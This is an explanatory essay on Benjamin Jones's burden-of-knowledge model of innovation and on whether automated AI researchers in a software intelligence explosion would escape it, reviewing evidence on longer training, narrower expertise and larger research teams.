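# Would Automated AI Researchers Escape the Rising Burden of Knowledge?

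## What is the burden of knowledge, and why ask whether AI would escape it?

The burden of knowledge is the increasing time and effort each new researcher needs to learn enough existing knowledge to add to it. The term comes from the economics of innovation, where Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University uses it to explain why research might get harder as a society learns more. People are born knowing nothing, so each researcher has to reach the knowledge frontier, the most advanced knowledge in a specialty, before pushing it outward. Every advance by one generation can therefore leave the next with more to learn.

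Jones (2005) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* that the problem arises because knowledge in people's heads is harder to transfer than other kinds of wealth. An owner can hand over a factory by signing a document, but a biochemist can't hand over their training that way, because people absorb information at a limited rate, can hold only so much of it, and have a limited lifetime in which to use it. Isaac Newton told Robert Hooke in 1676 that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones replies that newcomers must first climb up the giants, and that the climb gets longer as knowledge accumulates.

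The burden doesn't have to rise as knowledge accumulates. A new theory sometimes replaces or simplifies many older results, so students can skip much of what their teachers had to learn. Jones connects this possibility with Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, and his mathematical model allows for it. Evidence that knowledge accumulates is therefore not enough to show that the burden rises.

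### What people do about it

The obvious response is to study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research. Someone who reaches the frontier at 30 instead of 25, and works until 65, loses five of forty productive years.

Researchers can also keep their training short by learning less of the field. Economists use breadth of expertise, written b, to mean the share of a body of knowledge that one researcher has mastered. A researcher with narrower expertise can start work sooner but can carry out fewer ideas alone. *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (Jones, 2009), the published version of the earlier working paper, treats both longer training and narrower expertise as reducing what an individual innovator can do.

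Researchers with narrow expertise then need each other, which leads to larger teams. Jones's example is the microprocessor, whose invention needed three people. Ted Hoff had the inspiration and worked out the theory with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip design, and the project began to lag. According to the writer Michael Malone, whose account Jones uses, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who could take the next step.

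Even a team that runs perfectly uses several people's time on one idea. Real teams also have to find the right member, explain the problem and wait for answers. Jones's formal model leaves out this coordination work by letting an innovator assemble a team instantly and without effort. The burden still slows research in the model, so better coordination could not remove the slowdown entirely.

### Two other reasons research gets harder

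Jones offers the burden as one explanation for why the number of people doing research in rich countries rose steeply while productivity growth stayed flat, a pattern growth economists had argued about for years. There are at least two other possible explanations, and both would still apply to an AI system that escaped the burden.

One is fishing out, where research gets harder because earlier researchers have already made the easiest discoveries. For example, a language model reasons better if the user tells it to "think step by step", a finding mentioned in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Testing that idea took only a few typed words. More recent gains in mathematics and coding have come from a much more demanding method, described in *What if automating AI R&D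 triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), in which models generate their own attempts at problems and learn from whether the attempts succeed. Even a researcher who had mastered everything written about language models would be too late to discover the step-by-step prompt.

The other is the duplication effect, which economists call stepping on toes. It is the loss when researchers working in parallel repeat each other's work. In December 2013 Diederik Kingma and Max Welling posted the variational autoencoder, a method for training neural networks that can generate new data such as images. Within about a month Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra had posted essentially the same method, developed independently. Commercial secrecy probably makes duplication worse. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the AI company Anthropic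 in 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Competitors who want that information will have to work it out themselves.

Fixing one of these problems would not fix the others. If every new doctoral student could take a pill containing everything known in the field, the burden of knowledge would vanish, but the easy discoveries would still be gone and two laboratories could still spend a year on the same result. A perfect public register of who is working on what would reduce the duplication but leave the other two problems alone. Fishing out has no comparable fix, short of finding new areas of research where easy discoveries remain.

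The three are much harder to tell apart in the data, since each looks like more research effort for the same amount of progress.

### The idea production function

Economists usually write the relation between research effort and progress as an equation called the idea production function. The version common in debates about AI descends from work by Paul Romer and by Charles Jones (a different economist from Benjamin Jones):

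growth of A per unit of time = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology. For AI software, A could stand for efficiency, meaning how much useful work a system gets from a given amount of computation. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, whether human or AI. The constant δ (delta) only sets the scale, so that the units on the two sides match.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well research effort adds up when people work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5. The standard explanation for a value below 1 is that researchers duplicate each other's work.

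β (beta) describes how quickly research gets harder as technology improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, which is δ · R^λ · A^(−β). With β at zero, the same research effort buys the same percentage improvement forever. With β at 1, every doubling of A halves the percentage improvement that a fixed group of researchers can achieve in a year.

In a hypothetical example where β = 1 and λ = 0.5, doubling the technology level halves the growth rate. Restoring the growth rate requires R^0.5 to double, so the research workforce has to quadruple. If λ were 1, doubling the workforce would be enough. Research productivity, meaning progress divided by research effort, falls in both cases, but it falls faster when λ is 0.5. The AI literature refers to the ratio λ/β as r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative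 research effort doubles. Progress can be self-reinforcing if r exceeds 1.

The equation has no separate term for the burden of knowledge. A burden that grows with A makes each researcher less productive as technology advances, and so does fishing out, so a β estimated from the history of human research includes both effects. Some of the burden may show up in R instead, if the count of researchers includes people who are still learning the field. The main reason to ask whether AI would escape the burden is that the answer affects forecasts. If part of the measured β comes from limits on human learning that AI systems don't share, then that β is too high for AI researchers, and forecasts that rely on it predict progress that is too slow. The forecasts would change very little if the burden accounts for only a small part of β.

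### Automated AI researchers and the software intelligence explosion

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that can do the work of a human who designs and improves AI systems. Some definitions are more demanding than others. Forethought means systems that could do every task in AI research and development, and so could replace any remote worker in research at a leading AI company. OpenAI means a system that works under human supervision, and says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it is making strong progress toward one by March 2028.

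In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, with no increase in computer chips. Software here includes the structure of the neural network, the algorithm that trains it, the training data, the prompts and the surrounding programs that let a model use tools. Forethought holds the hardware constant to ask whether better software alone could sustain the acceleration, since new chips take years to design and manufacture, while new software can be used almost immediately.

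Chan and colleagues describe the loop as one in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and that workforce then builds better AI systems. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. At full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply this workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States, each of whom had to be educated first, took seven decades to grow that much.

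Chan and colleagues list four kinds of friction that could slow the loop: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as long training runs. Under diminishing returns, they include the exhaustion of easy discoveries, duplicated effort and the difficulty of dividing up valuable research. They do not list the learning researchers must do to reach the frontier. Leaving it out might be reasonable if AI systems really do escape that burden. But their case for diminishing returns draws on the history of fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where human researchers always had to do that learning.

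AI systems already do a large share of the work, but people still direct most of it. According to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of labour by AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, for every workday of human labour. The company also said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four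 to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. More automated work also does not translate directly into faster progress, although *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at roughly twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks.

### What would count as an escape

"Escape" bundles together several claims that could come apart, so it is worth splitting into four questions.

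**Can AI systems reach the frontier cheaply?** Jones's argument depends on knowledge being hard to pass from one person to another. A trained AI model, however, is a file that a company can copy, so by Jones's distinction its knowledge is more like a factory, which can change hands, than a degree. Somebody still has to pay for the training, and the frontier keeps moving after the training ends. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more, so a model may need another way to learn what researchers found in the meantime.

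Language models train on text from far more fields than any person could study, but this doesn't guarantee that they have mastered each field up to its frontier, or that a model with two specialties will notice when an idea from one solves a problem in the other. If a single system could do both reliably, researchers in Hoff and Mazor's position would not need to find someone with Faggin's expertise.

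**Would groups of AI systems avoid the costs of teams?** Even a very broad system would probably work alongside many others, because there is more research than one copy can do. Copies of one model begin with the same knowledge, so they should have much less to explain to each other. But they might also tend to have the same ideas and miss the same mistakes. In that case, the similarity that relieves them of the burden would also lead them to duplicate more work, and λ would fall.

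**Would any of this change the pace of progress?** Even if the answer to every question above is yes, the pace might change little. For example, fishing out might account for most of the decline in research productivity, or experiments might be limited by computing power rather than expertise. The size of the effect also depends on whether the burden was still growing. Sparing researchers a fixed ten years of schooling raises their output once, but research then gets harder at the same rate as before. Relieving the burden lowers β only if the burden would otherwise have kept rising.

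## How does a growing stock of knowledge slow research in Jones's model?

In Jones's model, researchers' expertise narrows only if knowledge deepens faster than people increase how much they learn. Jones (2010), in *As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?*, points out that the number of scientific papers grows by about 5.5% a year, so someone who learned a fixed number of papers would know a share of the total that halves roughly every 13 years. But people study more when education pays better. Jones uses the model to work out how much more they study, how far their expertise narrows anyway, and how much this slows progress.

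### Choosing what to learn

Each person in the model chooses once, at birth, whether to be a production worker or an innovator. Production workers make goods and need no education. Innovators have ideas that make production workers more productive, and they earn money by licensing those ideas to firms. Before they can start, they have to pay for an education that takes them to the knowledge frontier.

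Jones arranges all the types of knowledge around a circle, where one stretch might be electronics, another biochemistry and another economics. An innovator picks a point on the circle as their specialty and a distance to cover from there. This distance is their breadth of expertise, b, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the whole circle. Knowledge has the same depth, D, everywhere on the circle, so the innovator has to learn b times D. Someone who covers a tenth of the circle when the depth is 50 units has to learn 5 units. If the depth doubles, the same 5 units cover only a twentieth of the circle.

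The cost of this education is

E = (bD)^c

where c describes how steeply the cost rises. Learning twice as much costs twice as much if c is 1, and four times as much if c is 2. Jones requires only that c be positive.

The depth of knowledge depends on how far technology has advanced:

D = X^d

Here X is the productivity of the economy, and d describes how much each advance adds to what newcomers must learn. When d is 1.5, a doubling of productivity makes knowledge about 2.8 times as deep. (Jones's papers use the Greek letters χ, σ, β, δ and ε for a, s, m, d and c. The letters differ because β and δ already have other meanings in the idea production function.)

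A new theory that simplifies enough old results makes d negative, because productivity rises while the depth of knowledge falls. Physics may have gone through a period like this between 1900 and 1927, when physicists developed quantum mechanics. Jones and the economist Bruce Weinberg studied the ages at which Nobel Prize winners finished their doctorates and did their prize-winning work. In physics, both ages fell during those years, reached their lowest point in the late 1920s as the theory became established, and then rose again. In the other prize fields, both ages rose throughout. This fits the idea that quantum mechanics left students with less to learn, although one case can't show how often new theories have this effect.

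### Having ideas and carrying them out

Ideas come to innovators at random, and each idea adds something to productivity. The output of one innovator, meaning how much they can expect to add to productivity in a year, is proportional to

X^a · L^(−s) · b^m

L is the number of people in the same specialty. The three exponents stand for three different influences on research:

- a is the effect of existing technology. It is positive if earlier discoveries give researchers better tools and more to build on, and negative if fishing out dominates.
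- s is the effect of crowding. Jones takes s to be positive because of the duplication effect. If s is 0.5, quadrupling the number of people halves what each one adds, and their total output only doubles.
- m is the effect of breadth. Innovators with broader expertise have more facts, theories and methods to combine into new ideas. If m is 0.5, an innovator with half the breadth produces about 29% less.

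Breadth also determines who can carry out an idea. Each idea requires expertise over a stretch of the circle that starts at the specialty of the person who has the idea and is random in length. In a 2004 draft, Jones contrasts a statistician, who might develop a new statistical method alone, with an engineer who has an idea for a new space shuttle and can't build it without help. The person who has the idea recruits as few people as will cover the stretch. An idea that requires half the circle takes three people if each covers a fifth, and five if each covers a tenth.

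These bigger teams do not slow progress in the model because recruiting costs nothing. The innovator with the idea keeps all the profit, since teammates are just willing to help for nothing. The slowdown comes entirely through m, because innovators with narrower expertise have fewer or smaller ideas. If m were zero, teams would still grow as expertise narrowed, but productivity would grow as fast as before. Jones notes that if teams cost something to assemble, innovators with narrow expertise would give up on more of their broad ideas. Real teams do cost something, so the model probably understates the damage from narrow expertise.

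The circle is also a crude representation of how fields relate. In the model, an idea that joins two distant specialties requires expertise in everything between them, whereas a real project might need only one biologist and one economist. Innovators in the model also know each type of knowledge either up to the frontier or not at all, so nobody can rely on a rough understanding of a colleague's field.

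### Why education rises even without a growing burden

Innovators choose their breadth by weighing the extra income it brings against the cost of the extra education it requires. A 1% increase in breadth always raises research income by about m% and the cost of education by about c%, so innovators do best when they spend a fixed fraction, m/c, of their lifetime research income on education.

This works only if c is larger than m. Otherwise innovators always gain by learning more, so they learn the entire circle. Jones sets that case aside as less interesting, which is reasonable for people, but it might be much more interesting for software.

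Innovators' lifetime incomes also have to keep pace with production workers', or nobody would choose research. Production wages rise with productivity, so when productivity doubles, lifetime incomes double and innovators spend twice as much on education.

All of this would happen even if d were zero, so that the frontier never got further away. The economy would still grow, each idea would have more users, and innovators would gain by learning more than the previous generation did. Their knowledge would broaden until it covered the whole circle. A trend towards longer education is therefore not enough to show that the burden is growing.

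Narrowing expertise is better evidence. If education spending rises in proportion to X, then the amount each innovator learns, bD, rises in proportion to X^(1/c). Dividing by the depth of knowledge, X^d, gives

b proportional to X^(1/c − d)

Expertise therefore narrows only if d is greater than 1/c. When c is 1, each doubling of productivity leads innovators to learn twice as much, so their expertise narrows only if the depth of knowledge more than doubles. When c is 2, learning gets harder more quickly, so expertise narrows if d is above 0.5. Jones argues that longer education and narrower expertise are especially hard to explain together without a growing burden of knowledge. If the frontier stood still, people who specialized more narrowly should need less education.

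The main version of the model treats education as an expense and leaves out the years it takes. Jones includes those years in an appendix, where the burden of knowledge can slow growth even if researchers' breadth of expertise stays constant.

### From narrower expertise to slower growth

The yearly increase in productivity is the output of one innovator multiplied by the number of innovators. Innovators spread themselves evenly around the circle to avoid crowding, so the number in each specialty grows at the same rate as the total. Dividing the yearly increase by X gives the growth rate of productivity, which is proportional to

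X^(a−1) · L^(1−s) · b^m

Steady growth requires this expression to stay constant. Let g be the growth rate of productivity and n the growth rate of the population, which is also the growth rate of L when growth is steady. Breadth changes at the rate −(d − 1/c)g. The growth rates of the three parts, each multiplied by its exponent, must cancel out:

(a − 1)g + (1 − s)n − m(d − 1/c)g = 0

Rearranging gives Jones's growth result:

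g = (1 − s) / (1 − a + m(d − 1/c)) × n

The term m(d − 1/c) represents the burden of knowledge. It multiplies how fast expertise narrows by how much the narrowing matters, and a larger value means slower growth.

Suppose s = 0.5, a = 0.2, m = 0.5, d = 1.5 and c = 1. These values are illustrative, not estimates. The denominator is 1 − 0.2 + 0.5 × (1.5 − 1) = 1.05, so productivity grows at 0.5/1.05 ≈ 0.476 times the rate of population growth. If d were 1, breadth would stay constant, the denominator would be 0.8, and productivity would grow at 0.625 times that rate. With the population growing at 1% a year, productivity would take about 146 years to double if expertise narrows and about 111 years if breadth stays constant.

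The table follows one doubling of productivity in both cases.

| When productivity doubles | Breadth constant (d = 1) | Expertise narrows (d = 1.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depth of knowledge | × 2 | × 2.83 |
| Knowledge each innovator learns | × 2 | × 2 |
| Breadth of expertise | unchanged | × 0.71 |
| Output of each innovator, before crowding | × 1.15 | × 0.97 |
| Innovators needed to keep the same growth rate | × 3.0 | × 4.3 |

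Existing technology makes research easier in this example, since a is positive. If breadth stayed constant, each innovator would add 15% more to productivity than before. But productivity is now twice as high, so each would have to add twice as much to produce the same percentage growth. Maintaining that growth therefore takes more innovators, and crowding makes each additional one less useful. Narrower expertise then slightly more than cancels the 15% gain.

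The size of the effect depends heavily on m. If m were 0.1, narrowing at the same speed would lower growth only from 0.625 to 0.588 times population growth. Evidence that researchers are becoming more specialized therefore doesn't show by itself how much specialization slows research.

The lecture slides *Human Capital and Innovation* (Jones, 2022) connect the model to the idea production function. The exponent λ is 1 − s, and β is the whole denominator of the growth result. In the example, narrowing expertise raises β from 0.8 to 1.05 and leaves λ at 0.5, so it also lowers r, the ratio of λ to β.

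The formula implies that a constant number of researchers could overcome the burden and sustain growth indefinitely if the denominator were zero. In the example, this requires a to be 1.25, compared with 1 if breadth stayed constant, because new knowledge has to be even more useful to make up for being harder to learn. Jones doesn't rule out new knowledge becoming that useful in the future, but doubts that this fits the record of the twentieth century. A scientific revolution could also overcome the burden in Jones's model by making d negative, at least for a while.

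### What the model assumes about human minds

The argument for the burden starts from the facts that people can't hand over knowledge as they would a machine, and that their learning speed, capacity and lifespan are limited. Any of these facts might not hold for software, but they play different roles in the model.

Because knowledge is hard to transfer, every innovator has to go through the education E personally, even if a thousand others have the same specialty. If one innovator could give their expertise to the others in that specialty, the average education needed per innovator would be tiny, and each could learn a much broader range of knowledge. The assumption that knowledge is hard to transfer might fail for a trained AI model, because a company can copy the model.

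The limited rate of learning matters most in the version of the model where education takes time. Jones suggests that better teaching could pass knowledge between generations faster, perhaps even faster than knowledge grows, but expects physiological limits. Software might not share those limits. Still, a single improvement in learning would only delay the narrowing of expertise. Suppose that c is 1 and that learning suddenly costs half as much. Innovators can then master twice the breadth of knowledge, which raises their output by 41% if m is 0.5. But expertise keeps narrowing with each advance, and if d is 1.5, it returns to its old breadth by the time productivity has quadrupled. To stop the narrowing permanently, the cost of learning would have to keep falling as knowledge deepens, or fall so low that innovators could always learn everything.

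Jones quotes Albert Einstein, who wrote in 1932 that "the assimilative power of the human intellect is and remains strictly limited". Jones's equations contain no such hard limit. An innovator could learn the whole circle by paying enough, so the model represents the limits of memory and attention through the rising cost of education. The assumption of limited capacity might fail for software if developers can build systems with more capacity, but those systems could still be expensive to train and run.

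Jones's model represents limited lifetimes with a constant risk of death. When someone dies, their education is lost, and their replacement starts with none. This assumption also might not apply to AI, because a stored AI model doesn't die. It could still become obsolete, though, and its successor might need its own training.

The model makes two further assumptions that are easier to overlook. First, people choose how much to learn by comparing the incomes they could earn, so education spending keeps pace with productivity. An AI system has no career to choose, and its developer might spend much more or much less on training than this rule implies. Second, innovators pay for their education only once and benefit from later advances in technology without further study. This understates how much human researchers need to learn, and might do the same for AI systems.

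### Six predictions about researchers

Growth figures alone can't show whether the model is right. If a were −0.05 and breadth stayed constant, the denominator in the example would again be 1.05 and growth would again be 0.476 times population growth. Fishing out and crowding would then explain the entire slowdown without the burden of knowledge. Jones therefore derives predictions about individual innovators that fishing out does not obviously imply.

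Three of them describe changes over time:

1. Each generation gets more education than the one before.
2. Expertise narrows if d is greater than 1/c.
3. Teams grow under the same condition.

The other three compare fields at a single time. For these, Jones gives each field its own circle, with its own depth of knowledge and its own supply of good research opportunities:

4. Innovators have narrower expertise in fields with deeper knowledge.
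5. Teams are larger in those fields.
6. Education does not vary across fields.

The last prediction is surprising, since deeper fields would seem to require more education. Suppose drug research has twice the depth of furniture design. If innovators in both fields started with the same breadth, education would cost more in drug research, so fewer people would enter. Crowding would then fall and incomes would rise until drug research was as attractive as furniture design. Conversely, a field with unusually good opportunities attracts people until crowding cancels the advantage. Innovators in both fields spend the same fraction of their income on education, so once lifetime incomes are equal, they spend the same amount, which buys half as much breadth in drug research.

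The model predicts equal education across fields only if people are free to enter whichever field pays best and the exponents are the same in every field. In patent data, Jones finds that inventors' age at first invention, a rough proxy for how long they trained, varies little between fields.

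## Are human researchers training longer, specializing more and working in larger teams?

Human researchers are probably training longer, specializing more and working in larger teams, although the evidence is much better for teams than for training. Economists can measure team size by counting the names on a paper, but they have to infer how long researchers trained and how broad their expertise is from indirect signs, such as their age at their first patent. It is also harder to show that the burden of knowledge caused these changes. Teams could have grown because equipment got more expensive, for example, or because email made it easier to work together.

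Much of the evidence on ordinary inventors comes from Jones's 2005 working paper, which tracks them by name across US patents from 1975 to 1999. Jones reports the same three trends in the 2009 journal version.

### Starting later

The patent database doesn't record how long anyone studied, so Jones uses age at first patent as a stand-in. The database doesn't record birth dates either, so Jones wrote a program that looked up inventors' names and zip codes on AnyBirthday.com, a website with birth dates for 135 million Americans. The program found a unique match for 56,281 of the 224,152 inventors with a zip code, or about a quarter.

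That quarter is not a random sample of inventors. For example, people with unusual names are presumably easier to match. Jones found that adjusting for the observable differences between matched and unmatched inventors barely changed the age trend, and that the matched inventors also showed the trends in teams and specialization. This makes a serious bias less likely, but differences that the patent records don't capture could still cause one.

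The patent database Jones used starts in 1975, so someone who got their first patent in 1970 could be mistaken for a beginner. To avoid this, Jones counted only people who first appeared after 1985 and were between 25 and 35 at the time. Their average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade in the main regression (the paper's summary gives 0.6). The rise appears in 29 of 36 technological fields, and shifts between fields and changes in team size don't explain it. But the data cover less than 15 years, so the total increase is under a year.

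In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2008) collected the ages at which Nobel Prize winners did their prize-winning work and 286 notable inventors made the advances listed in two almanacs of technology. The average age rose by about six years over the twentieth century, or about eight after adjusting for field and country of birth.

Part of the eight-year rise happened because the population got older. If there are more 50-year-old researchers, more discoveries will come from 50-year-olds, even if productivity at each age stays the same. Jones used census data on Americans' ages to separate this effect from changes in productivity at different ages. Those changes accounted for about 60% of the rise, and the ageing population accounted for the rest.

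The change in productivity came almost entirely at the start of careers. Jones estimates that great innovators typically became active in research at age 23 in 1900 and at age 31 in 2000. They did not make up for the lost years by becoming more productive later in life.

Longer training is the obvious explanation for the delay, and some direct evidence supports it. The age at which Nobel winners completed their highest degree rose by about four years over the century. Figures from the US National Research Council, which Jones cites in the working paper, show that ordinary doctoral students also finished at older ages across all major fields between 1967 and 1986 because they spent longer in their programmes.

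Jones also used the two world wars to test whether researchers could do without some of this training. Nobel winners who were between their undergraduate and graduate degrees when either war began finished their doctorates about two years later than expected. Those interrupted by the Second World War also did their prize-winning work two to three years later, although the First World War had little effect on the age at which winners did this work. It seems people had to make up the training they missed. This is good evidence that training matters, but it doesn't show that researchers need more of it than they used to.

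Jones doubts that people study longer mainly because they expect to live longer and so have more time to benefit. A ten-year-old in 1900 could already expect to live past 60, and few great discoveries come after that age. Rising research costs might matter in some fields, if young scientists need a longer apprenticeship to build the reputation that wins grants. But the age of great achievement also rose substantially among economists, who have little need for large grants.

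Even so, Jones's model predicts longer training in any growing economy, so it matters more whether expertise has narrowed at the same time.

### Narrower expertise

Jones measures specialization by how often inventors change fields between consecutive patents, using 414 technology categories. Jones assumes that inventors with broad expertise can change fields more easily. Jones counts only inventors working alone, since a narrow specialist can enter a new field by joining a team that already knows it.

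The end of the database in 1999 also distorts this measure. Inventors are more likely to change fields after a long gap between patents, but an inventor with a patent in 1996 has only three years to appear again. Field changes would therefore seem to get rarer towards 1999 even if inventors were changing fields as often as before. To avoid this, Jones compares only patents applied for within three years of each other and granted within three years of application. This limits the results to 1975 to 1993 and to inventors who patent fairly quickly.

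The probability of changing fields fell by about 0.3 percentage points a year, which Jones interprets as a 6% increase in specialization per decade. The decline appeared in 34 of 36 fields and was statistically significant in 20. The rate is about the same when Jones uses 6 or 36 broad categories instead of 414.

This is a fairly indirect measure. Inventors might stay in a field because it is going well. Solo inventors may also have become less typical of inventors as teams became more common. If people with wide-ranging ideas increasingly recruit partners, the remaining solo patents will tend to be narrow, and solo inventors will seem more specialized even if inventors as a whole are not.

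In a large study of papers and patents published in *Nature* in 2025, Hill and colleagues, including Jones, examined what happens to researchers who change direction. They scored each new work from 0 to 1 by how far it moved from its authors' earlier work. For papers, they compared the journals cited in the new paper with those the author had cited before. A score of 0 means that the author is drawing on the same mix of sources as usual, and a score of 1 means that the author is working in an area completely new to them, though not necessarily new to science.

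The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. Hill and colleagues call this the pivot penalty. Jones compared the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s in a talk transcribed in the San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026). The penalty appeared in all three periods, and the drop in impact got steeper over time. Jones attributes the steeper drop to the burden of knowledge, because people who know a smaller share of the available tools and ideas are less prepared for a move of the same distance.

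An anonymous reviewer suggested several other explanations for this pattern in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), which assesses an earlier version of the study. For example, the rewards for changing direction might take longer to arrive, or journals' preferences might have changed. The second possibility matters most for the trend, because if journals have become less likely to accept work from outsiders, the penalty would get steeper even if researchers knew as much about other fields as before. The reviewer also questioned the use of journals rather than fields to measure distance.

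*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that doctoral applicants who try to change disciplines already face a penalty in admissions. They have little professional standing to lose, so losing an established reputation can't fully explain the penalty for changing fields. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of the penalty. Perhaps those applicants really do know more about the field, or perhaps the letter just reassures the admissions committee.

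People who changed disciplines and enrolled were less likely to graduate, so the committee's doubts don't fully explain their difficulties either. They were also no more likely to become exceptionally successful researchers, so there was no sign that a few outstanding careers made up for the lower graduation rate.

Researchers can also be worse off if they keep to the same topic while their field changes. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) studies machine learning researchers during the shift to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Those who kept rigidly to their old topics continued to publish, but their work tended to be less influential. The pivot penalty is an average, so it is of little help in deciding whether a particular researcher should change topics.

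### Larger teams

The average US patent had 1.70 inventors in 1975 and 2.25 at the end of Jones's data, an increase of 32%, or about 12% a decade. Teams grew faster on patents from within the United States, at 17% a decade. Team size increased in all 36 fields and for all seven types of patent owner, including companies and governments.

Jones also compared fields with different amounts of existing knowledge. The average drug patent in the data had 2.90 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. As a rough measure of the knowledge behind each patent, Jones counted the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with higher counts had larger teams. Among those with the highest counts, an increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with about one extra inventor.

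Larger teams tended to cite slightly fewer patents directly, so this isn't because they cite more. The same increase in ancestry went with a rise of at most 0.1 years in the age at first patent. This fits the surprising prediction that people in deeper fields specialize and collaborate more but don't train for longer.

Academic papers show the same growth over a longer period. The main study, by Stefan Wuchty, Jones and Brian Uzzi (2007), analysed 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. Between the 1950s and 2000, the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5. Teams grew in 170 of 171 fields of science and engineering, all 54 fields of social science, and 24 of 27 fields in the arts and humanities, according to the summary of the results in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013).

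That is about as general as a trend in science gets, but a growing burden of knowledge is only one possible cause.

Expensive equipment very likely explains some of the growth in teamwork in physics and laboratory science. *A Review of Economic Perspectives on Collaboration in Science* (Furman and Gaule, 2013) points out that scientists can save money by sharing equipment, materials and data. The extreme case is the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, which no individual could build or run. Equipment can't explain much of the growth in mathematics, where the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57%. The share also rose in the social sciences, from 17.5% in 1955 to 51.5% in 2000.

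**Looser rules about authorship.** Someone who would once have got a line in the acknowledgements might now be listed as an author, especially in laboratory sciences. Teams would then look larger although nobody was working differently. But this wouldn't make solo inventors change fields less often, or delay anyone's first patent. It also fits poorly with the growing success of team papers. In science and engineering, they received 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000, and removing authors' citations of their own work makes only a modest difference. If the extra authors contributed nothing, it would be odd for that advantage to grow. (Citations don't settle whether large teams are as original as small ones, which is a separate dispute.)

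Funding and career incentives could explain why university teams have grown. Furman and Gaule note that some funders explicitly reward teams. Academics who need a steady supply of publications might also prefer a share in several projects to full credit for one. These incentives are a less plausible explanation for the growth of teams behind company-owned patents.

**Cheaper communication** is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Email and cheap travel make collaboration easier in every field, including mathematics. They could also explain specialization, because researchers who can easily find a partner have less need to learn the partner's subject. Cheaper communication wouldn't obviously lengthen training, but in Jones's model rising incomes could, even if the knowledge frontier stood still. Together, the two might therefore produce all three trends without a growing burden of knowledge.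 Coauthorship in some fields has been rising since about 1900, long before email, but telephones and faster travel could have helped then.

Long-run trends can't easily separate these explanations, because knowledge accumulated at the same time as communication got cheaper. A better test would be a case where the knowledge frontier suddenly moved in some fields but not in others.

### When Soviet mathematics reached the West

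The collapse of the Soviet Union came close to that. Soviet mathematicians were among the best in the world, but their government restricted foreign travel, publication abroad and access to foreign journals. Some Soviet journals were translated, but much of the work was unknown in the West. The restrictions ended around 1990, and the results became available there within a few years.

The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A mathematician from the Soviet Union then told him that researchers there had already studied similar questions extensively. Diaconis described this to the *New York Times* in 1990 as gaining access to "a whole new world".

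Western mathematicians suddenly had much more to learn in some subfields than in others. Agrawal and colleagues used a ranking of 33 subfields by the ratio of Soviet to American papers in the late 1980s. They compared the top three (integral equations, Fourier analysis and partial differential equations) with the bottom three (geometry, manifolds, and commutative rings and algebras). Email and air travel got cheaper for everyone, so neither should have affected one group much more than the other. The study covers papers from 1970 to 2010 and excludes any with a Soviet author, so new partnerships with Soviet mathematicians can't directly account for the results.

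In the three subfields where the Soviets had been strongest, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 in the two decades before 1990 to 1.78 in the two decades after. In the other three, it rose from 1.26 to 1.55. After adjusting for differences between years and subfields, Agrawal and colleagues estimate that teams grew about 8% more in the Soviet-heavy subfields. The gap between the two groups was stable before 1990, then widened until the end of the data, becoming statistically significant after about eight years.

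Mathematicians in the Soviet-heavy subfields also began citing more Soviet work than those in the other group, which supports the idea that they were absorbing the new knowledge. The increase came mostly from papers with larger teams.

Specialization also increased. Agrawal and colleagues counted the narrow topics in which each author had published over the previous five years. The number fell by 7% in the Soviet-heavy subfields relative to the others, but by only about 1% when they followed the same individuals over time. So most of the change seems to come from a shift in who was publishing, rather than from established mathematicians narrowing their interests. For authors five years into their careers, the relative fall was 6%. This is roughly what Jones's model implies, because it assumes people choose the breadth of their expertise before they start research.

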